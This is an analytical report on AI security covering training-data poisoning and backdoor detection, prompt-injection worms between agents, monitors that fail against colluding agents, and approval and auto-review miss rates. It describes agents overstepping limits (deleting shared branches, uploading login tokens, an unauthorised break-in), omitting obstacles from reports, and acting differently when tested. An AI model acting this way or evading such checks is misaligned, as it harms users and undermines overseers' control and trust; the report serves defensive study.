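Testing a model's outputs is a weak defence against poisoning. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) points out that a compromised model can seem to work perfectly if the trigger never appears in the tests. Hu and colleagues saw this with their poisoned agents, which never wrote the harmful command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

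More tests of the same kind would not help. If a model behaves well on a million ordinary prompts, a tester can be confident that it rarely misbehaves on such prompts, but learns nothing about prompts with the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work if it is long or unusual. There are about 309 million (26⁶) possible strings of six lower-case letters, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the right one. Testers are more likely to use a trigger such as a company's name by accident, but mainly if they use the model as people at that company do.

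### Searching the training data

There is too much training data for people to find the poison by reading it beforehand. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 30 million words a year. At that rate, one trillion words would take about 33,000 years.

Programs can screen training documents, and they can be strict because a developer with hundreds of millions of documents loses little by discarding a few million harmless ones. If a filter on incoming mail discards a genuine message, by contrast, the user may miss something important.

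Making a filter catch nearly all the poisoned documents is harder. In the 250-document study, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so suppose a filter must leave no more than 100.

| Documents the attacker gets past other checks | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

An attacker can also write documents that contain little for a filter to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created harmless-looking fine-tuning data with a hidden bias. The filters whose detection rates they measured caught less than 6% of it, even when they gave a filter an exact description of the attack. The same filters removed every poisoned example in a standard attack with a conspicuous trigger, so they are still useful against cruder attacks.

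Filtering has worked better when developers want to keep a model ignorant of a whole subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on dangerous topics before pretraining made models more than ten times as resistant to later tampering as the best post-training methods. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made protein models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their other abilities. Both studies filtered out known subjects, which is much easier than finding a few hundred poisoned documents that could be about anything.

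### Looking inside the model

A developer can also search the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft (2026) published research towards a scanner for publicly downloadable models. Because models memorise some of their training data, the scanner has the model generate text freely and looks for pieces of a trigger in that text.

A vaguer trigger may leave fewer traces in the text a model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it, but that text stood out when the researchers compared the suspect model's internal activity with another model's.

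Detection is also harder when the attacker uses few poisoned examples. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) introduces a method that tries to identify which task an attacker has targeted. It identified the right task for 23 of 36 models poisoned with 50 examples, but for only 11 of 36 poisoned with 10. It did much better on models where the attack worked well. When given the task to examine, it detected 49 of the 53 models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time.

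Attackers can adapt to these methods too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the parameters of two small models without running them and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew about it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that attackers can also evade detectors that look for unusual internal activity, by training the backdoor to make that activity look normal.

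Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. An attacker can keep revising an email until it works, but cannot change the copy of a poisoned web page that is already in a developer's dataset. Developers benefit from this only if they inspect the data and the model, and only if the attacker did not anticipate their methods.

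### Training text that comes back out

Memorisation helps the scanner, but it can also make a model disclose text it should not. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract long passages of published books from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced text from the books without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most, although the researchers warn against concluding that it generally memorises more than the others. For many books, a model reproduced at least part of the first chapter almost word for word and then drifted from the original.

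These tests underestimate how much the models had memorised, since a model may have stored a passage even if nobody finds a prompt that makes it reproduce the passage. The models are also from 2025, so the results do not show how current ones behave.

Checking outputs is more useful against leaks of training data than against backdoors, because the developer can compare an answer with the training data before the user sees it. But like the password filter described earlier, a search for exact matches will miss text that the model has reworded or encoded. Leaving a private document out of the training data is safer, provided no other copy remains in it.

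### Learning from other models' output

Much of what models write ends up online, where developers collect it to train later models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on model output can cause model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour narrows.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a program estimates the range of people's heights from n samples, generates n new heights from its estimate, and makes the next estimate from those. A small sample tends to miss the very tall and the very short. With the usual maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance (a measure of spread) after t rounds is

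v_t = v₀ × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples per round, only about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

Now suppose that each sample has a probability α of coming from a real person. The expected variance then never falls below this share of the original:

α(1 − 1/n) / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − 1/n)]

With 100 samples per round, that is about 50% if 1% of the samples are real and 91% if 10% are. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a more general version of the problem, finding that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

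Researchers still disagree about whether mixing in human text prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises the dispute. In some studies, errors levelled off when researchers kept all earlier data, including the original human data, and added synthetic data to it. Other researchers argue that this only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even in a mixture. One theoretical result is that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

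Part of this disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Others use the term for a decline that continues until the model is useless. A model that settles at a somewhat higher error rate has collapsed by the first definition but not the second. Human text seems able to prevent the continuing decline, but it does not make synthetic text as good as human text.

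The amount of fresh real data needed also depends on the kind of model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. They stayed stable with 90% fresh real data in each round but drifted steadily with 10%, which would have been plenty in the height example. Real models make other mistakes besides missing rare cases, and those mistakes can build up.

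Model collapse is easier to notice than a backdoor because it affects ordinary outputs, although a general test may not cover the rare facts that disappear first. Developers can also keep older collections of human writing to train on. They already use carefully chosen synthetic data to improve models, so the greater risk comes from synthetic text they collect unknowingly.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

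Even a developer who knows that a model wrote some data may not know what a new model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student was then more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

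In the original experiments, the trait passed on reliably only if teacher and student started from the same base model, with the same parameters. Later work found that this requirement is a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the two models shared. The table gives its results for small Pythia models trained on lists of numbers. A control student learned from a teacher without the preference.

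| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase in the preferred animal's probability, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting parameters nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Other experiments fit this pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Ordinary sentences may transfer a trait between different models more readily than numbers do, since the hidden bias in Draganov and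 colleagues' data passed between models from different companies.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system message in testing differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after adjusting all the parameters of a small model. The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student that became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different base model did not improve.

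Subliminal learning can also produce a backdoor that checking the poisoned data alone would not reveal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same model without the German instruction. A student trained on all the lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

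Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provide a contrast. If every list is for Michael, nothing in the data links the teacher's slight oddities to that name in particular. When the data also includes normal lists for other people, the name distinguishes the odd ones. But in the 250-document study, adding clean data made little difference, and Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the poisoned share of the data. No single rule about the amount of poison covers all these attacks, so a developer has to test the complete mixture.

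### Repair, reach and who can check

Poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model or any models built from it. A trigger limits how often the harm occurs, but the attacker may choose one that appears only at a bank or a government office. A leaked passage mainly harms the people it belongs to or describes. Recycled output could affect even more people than a poisoned model, because several companies may collect the same text, but the damage is likely to be gradual.

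Poisoning is also difficult to undo. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but the agents' backdoor survived ordinary post-training. Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain from scratch. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies. Nobody can recall a leaked passage either, though the developer can block further copies. After a model collapses, its developer can train a new one on older human text if someone has kept it.

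Customers can do little about any of this because they usually see neither the training data nor the parameters, but they can limit what the model does. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, since a backdoored agent still has to issue a harmful command, and a list of permitted commands can block it without anyone knowing the trigger. The list would not stop a backdoor that biases advice or adds a subtle flaw to a program.

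The developer can check much more, and the best time is before training, when removing a document takes almost no effort. If another model wrote the text, the company that ran that model is best placed to record the text's origin. Subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same base. These models often belong to one company, which can record which model wrote each dataset and what instructions that model had at the time.

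## Messages between agents

When one agent sends a message to another, the same text is the sender's output and the recipient's input. If an email assistant asks a payments agent to pay a bill, for example, a filter that checks only the wording would give the same result at either end, so it would not matter where the operator put it.

Software at the sending end can detect that the assistant has just read a stranger's email, while software at the receiving end can check what the payments agent is able to do and what its owner has authorised. A check at the receiving end will miss the stranger's involvement unless the message includes a record of where its contents came from.

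### Prompts that copy themselves

Two experiments in 2024 showed that the worm-like attacks mentioned earlier were possible. Morris II spread through email assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing later messages. Prompt Infection spread through messages that agents sent directly to one another. In both cases, the model repeated the planted text in its output, which carried the attack to the next model.

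*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which builds on both, argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, and that this inverts the traditional view of integrity. However, Biba's rules from the 1970s already restricted both reading and writing.

An attack can also spread between assistants that never contact each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who share ordinary files and ask their own assistants to read and write them. A poisoned file contained instructions for an assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send every new document through the attacker's server, which added a copy of the attack. In simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

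The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs to find. A list of approved outside servers would block this version of it. A classifier that checked notes before an assistant saved them caught every infected note but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found more resistance to ideas that spread by persuasion. They prompted one of six coding agents to win the others over by message. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

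### Requests from another agent

An agent may follow an instruction from another agent that it would refuse from a user or a document. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install a malicious program. They counted a model as vulnerable if it did so at least once in up to 18 tries.

| Where the request came from | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
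| The user's message | 17 of 18 |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

The evidence of extra trust in other agents comes from only three models, because the others had not resisted the user or the document. The test also changed the sender, the agent's task and the context all at once. The second agent's only job was to run the commands it received, and it received this one without the suspicious document. It may have been following its role, with little reason to be suspicious.

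*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison on 20 tasks in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. In one condition, the user directly asked for a forbidden action. In another, the model inherited an unfinished record of work that ended with a tool call for the same action, and the user wrote only "Continue". The table gives the share of tasks in which the model carried out the forbidden action.

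| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each model tried each task once per condition, so small differences mean little, and Qwen's difference is a single task. But the increases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 are large, and no task changed in the opposite direction. The researchers presented the record as the model's own earlier work, so the result applies best to agents that take over a job and less well to agents that receive a message from a stranger.

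The ready-made tool call seems to matter most. When Wu and colleagues cut the record short, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still contained a complete tool call and in none of the other 38. They recommend that the recipient recheck its authority before acting, whatever the previous agent decided. Passing on facts and goals without a pending action might also help, but they did not test that.

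Some newer models are more careful about following other agents' example. *The Troy Moment* (2026) reports that Claude Fable did not treat what other agents did as permission, and that OpenAI's Sol largely ignored it. A forged authorisation had more effect on Sol, which treated it as a genuine conflict over authority.

Ordinary software can verify who sent a message, so a model doesn't have to judge a claim of identity from its wording. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email and chat accounts. They found that the agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners and were vulnerable to impersonation. The trial shows that such failures happen, but doesn't measure how often. Verifying the sender would help with some of them, but it can't show whether an attacker has already compromised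 that sender.

### When an attack spreads and when it dies out

The spread of an attack depends on how many agents each compromised agent infects. Suppose it messages m others, a share a of them obey, and a share b of those pass the attack on. The average number of new spreaders is

R = m × a × b

If m is 10, a is 20% and b is 60%, then R is 1.2 and the attack tends to grow. Halving any of the three reduces R to 0.6, and the attack dies out. The next table shows the number of agents that obey, including those that do harm without passing the attack on. All the figures are invented.

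| Change | Agents that obey each spreader | New spreaders, R | Average total that obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.2 | No limit until the attack runs out of new agents |
| Half as many messages | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Half as many recipients obey | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Half as many of those pass it on | 2 | 0.6 | 5 |

The last column adds up the spreaders from every round. With R at 0.6, one spreader leads on average to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 spreaders in total, including itself. Safeguards on reading and writing are interchangeable for stopping the spread, but not for preventing harm, because an agent that obeys an attack without forwarding it can still delete its owner's files. Better resistance to incoming messages prevents that harm, while a filter on forwarded attacks does not.

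Even with R at 1.2, an attack that starts with one agent dies out about 66% of the time, if each message succeeds or fails independently. A developer who sees no outbreak in a few trials has therefore learned little about whether one could happen.

In a similar calculation, *AgentWorm* (2026) projects 2.0 and 4.2 new cases per infected agent, using measured success rates of 40% and 84% and assuming five contacts per agent. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. However, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Checking the most widely shared files first would therefore be more efficient than checking all files equally.

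*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds to the calculation how long an agent stays compromised and whether the attack survives in its stored files. Detecting the attack and cancelling the agent's passwords shorten the compromise, and write-protecting the files an agent loads at startup makes the attack less likely to survive. According to the paper, real systems break the calculation's assumptions. If many agents share a password or a server, one compromise can affect all of them at once.

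### Who controls each end

A company that runs its own team of agents can limit who messages whom, filter what the agents send, and train or instruct the recipients. On an open network, it cannot control what a stranger's agent sends, so it has to protect its own agents when they read. It can still filter its own agents' outgoing messages, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so it has less reason to pay for the filter.

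To control both ends, a company also has to know every channel. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing coding agents and found that one program's default settings let supposedly separate test environments exchange data over a shared network. Turning off the receiving environment's network access closed the channel. Agents can also find channels outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they wrote to a public wiki.

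Even a careful recipient may be unable to recognise harm spread over several conversations. In a test from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about one weekday. Each question looked harmless, but together the answers revealed the professor's week. In every run, the professor's agent shared availability and named events on the calendar. Limiting what it disclosed about the calendar would have worked better than filtering the questions.

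### ORBIT

Most studies test one defence against one attack. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test system and uses it to compare four defences against several attacks. In its main coding test, agents work on separate problems in shared software. The attacker controls either one agent, which tries to insert a security flaw, or two agents that work together.

The first defence adds security advice to the agents' instructions. The second is a monitor, a language model that judges each action separately. The third is a guardian, a similar model that also considers earlier actions. The fourth is the dual-model design described earlier. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

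| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security advice | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model design | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian worked well against one agent but made no measurable difference against two colluding agents. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, so the dual-model design's 24% is not evidence that it works against collusion. The attacks came from fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor would probably do better than 12%.

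The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though agents usually recovered by trying again and completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but raised the attack success rate from 12% to 30%. With the dual-model design, the share of software problems solved fell by 9.2 percentage points because the design's summaries left out useful details.

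Splitting a task between agents can also make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests from its own user. In a separate browser test, Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of harmful requests when working alone and 36% when a coordinating agent divided the work. Security advice cut the rate from 36% to 7%, although similar advice had little effect on the compromised coding agent.

To catch collusion, a monitor probably has to connect the actions of different agents. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile email that leads one agent to look up staff addresses and another to send internal messages. Each step looks legitimate until someone traces both back to the email. The paper's system traces these links by combining agents' messages with records of the files and network connections the agents use.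 On ten multi-agent scenarios, it scored 85.3% for identifying the individual parts of an attack but only 66.7% for the complete path, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

### Teams that fail without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm together when nobody is attacking them. Investigators from the evaluation group METR (2026) and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face mentioned earlier. A less dramatic problem is that each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody checks the combined result.

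*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement on each of five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

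No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 septic patients would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

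In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on one task, therefore don't predict how safely a team will handle a different task.

A language model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance, so most of that gap must have another cause.

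The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, with a single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| A programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
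| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Having this lead worked well in the sepsis task but made little difference in the news task, where the small gain could be chance. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement. Group chat helped some models but not others. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

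All the models came from one company, and both tasks forced a trade-off, so some of the safety gain came with worse results on cost or readership. Still, the sepsis result points to a problem that checking messages would not solve. A programmer's message that its part is finished and passes its tests may be true. To find the missed patients, someone has to run the complete program on real data and have the authority to change it.

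Checking messages is more useful when one agent may be hostile, while assigning responsibility helps more when honest agents leave gaps between their jobs. A team may need both, because a safety lead who can change every file would be a valuable target for an attacker. A monitor like ORBIT's could check the lead's actions while the lead tests the team's finished work, but neither experiment combined the two.

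## Harm without an attacker, and where review effort pays

The teams in the sepsis test built a program that missed patients even though nobody had tried to mislead them. Single agents also do harm by mistake, and filtering what they read does not help when none of it is hostile. Better training can make mistakes rarer, but once an agent has chosen a harmful action, only a check on the action can stop it. The more harm comes from mistakes, the stronger the case for putting review effort into outputs.

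### Agents that do more than the user asked

Anthropic keeps a log of cases of its agents misbehaving inside the company. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but took a step the user had not intended.

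Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three more actions, which an automatic reviewer blocked. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes on about two thousand pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

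Anthropic's accounts mention no planted text in any of these cases, so a filter on incoming text would probably have found nothing. A rule on where internal reports may go would have stopped the leak to the public site.

Rules that limit how an agent combines inputs and outputs can miss these cases too. One of Meta's examples for its Rule of Two is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. The agent satisfies the rule if filtering data by author keeps out untrusted data. But it can still reach and change live systems, so an overeager agent could damage a database.

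### Counting attacks and mistakes

It would help to know what share of all harm comes from attacks. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager.
- It makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect, such as assuming that only its own tests use a shared resource.
- Someone has injected instructions into what it reads.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

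Anthropic does not publish how many incidents fall under each. Its best-documented set of real cases contains 52 overeager actions. It collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

A larger set of sessions also leaves the question open. Anthropic took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This measure counts both injected actions and mistakes, since the user requests neither. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and people who choose different settings may do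 different work.

Published attacks are also hard to count. Many, like EchoLeak, were found by researchers looking for weaknesses, so comparing the number of reports with a company's accident log would mix potential harm with actual harm. Reliably separating harm caused by attacks from harm caused by accidents would require a random sample of sessions, with enough of each session's history for an investigator to trace every harmful action to its cause.

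Researchers have paid far more attention to what agents take in than to what they do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with weaknesses in how agents take in information, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with actions, such as the misuse of tools. The reviewers consider this out of line with the real risks, but a count of papers cannot show that. They also classify an injection that ends in a harmful tool call under input, although it involves both input and action.

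As models improve, mistakes will probably also make up more of the remaining harm, if they decline more slowly than successful attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, only 0.09% of injection attempts succeeded on average against recent Claude models running without any review of their actions.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Even without an attacker, an agent can cause harm by what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was already less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In two tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially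 reduce these omissions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a shop's prices from a supplier's new list. The list is missing, so the agent uses last month's and reports that it has updated the prices. It had permission to read the old list and change the prices, so each tool call would pass a check. The user could have corrected the problem in a minute if the agent had mentioned that the new list was missing.

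A reviewer can see the mismatch by comparing the report with the record of tool calls, which includes a failed attempt to open a file. Ordinary code could list every failed call beside the agent's summary. The list would contain some clutter, since agents often hit errors and then fix them properly, but it would not depend on the agent's judgement about what the user needs to know.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception". The name suggests intent, but an omission harms a user who relies on the report just as much when the model didn't mean to conceal anything.

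Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the other results. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score would mean worse alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test could take more improper actions in a real office than in a simulated one.

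### People who click "approve"

The traditional check on an agent's actions is to ask its user. Anthropic more recently reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% mentioned earlier. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. The two rates are not directly comparable, because users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, while most permission requests are for routine commands that should be approved.

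A better test is whether people notice a request they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing except record the answer.

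The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who approve quickly may also get through more requests, which would explain some of the drop.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on their own code, so 13.6% may understate the rate in real work. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. Even so, the result is far from the perfect approver in the Flowsh experiment. Flowsh asks for approval less often, which should reduce fatigue. But if a rested reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one 5%, eliminating fatigue would still leave 83% uncaught.

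Reviewers may pay attention to a request and still not understand it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its basic security principles: a user may allow a harmful action because they do not understand the request, and an administrator may write a policy that permits too much. Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail if its user blindly confirms a warning.

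Many users also turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Without automatic review, these users would in practice have no review.

A company may therefore get more from people's judgement by asking for it rarely and about larger decisions. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users will engage with a question such as "Shall I delete these 40 branches?" if it comes before the work begins. The study did not test whether they would spot a dangerous step inside a long plan.

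### Letting a model review the actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic review, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for individual subscribers and small teams. Auto mode combines the two checks described earlier: a scan of tool results for injected instructions and a reviewing model that approves or blocks actions.

Anthropic sends only some actions to the reviewer. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits. Typed commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewer, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding.

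| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

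The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. So even a check on outputs needs one trusted input, the user's request.

Without the tool results, the reviewer cannot tell whether an agent told to "cancel my job" looked up the job's number or made it up. It also could not detect the doctored invoice, because the false account number arrived in a tool result.

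In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer noticed that a command would overwrite shared history or delete something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

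How much auto mode misses depends heavily on the test.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

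The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports on an early stress test that used scenarios from running company software. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so auto mode should miss more of them than of the obvious dangers in Anthropic's study. But many risky changes never reached the reviewer because the agent made them by editing files inside the project, and those edits are exempt from review. The exemption is reasonable for ordinary code but riskier for a settings file that a live system will load, since someone may notice the edit only after it takes effect.

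The 17% figure is the most relevant to unprompted harm because it comes from actions that really happened. But it is based on only 52 actions, so even if the sample is representative, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Having a tester review the commands auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

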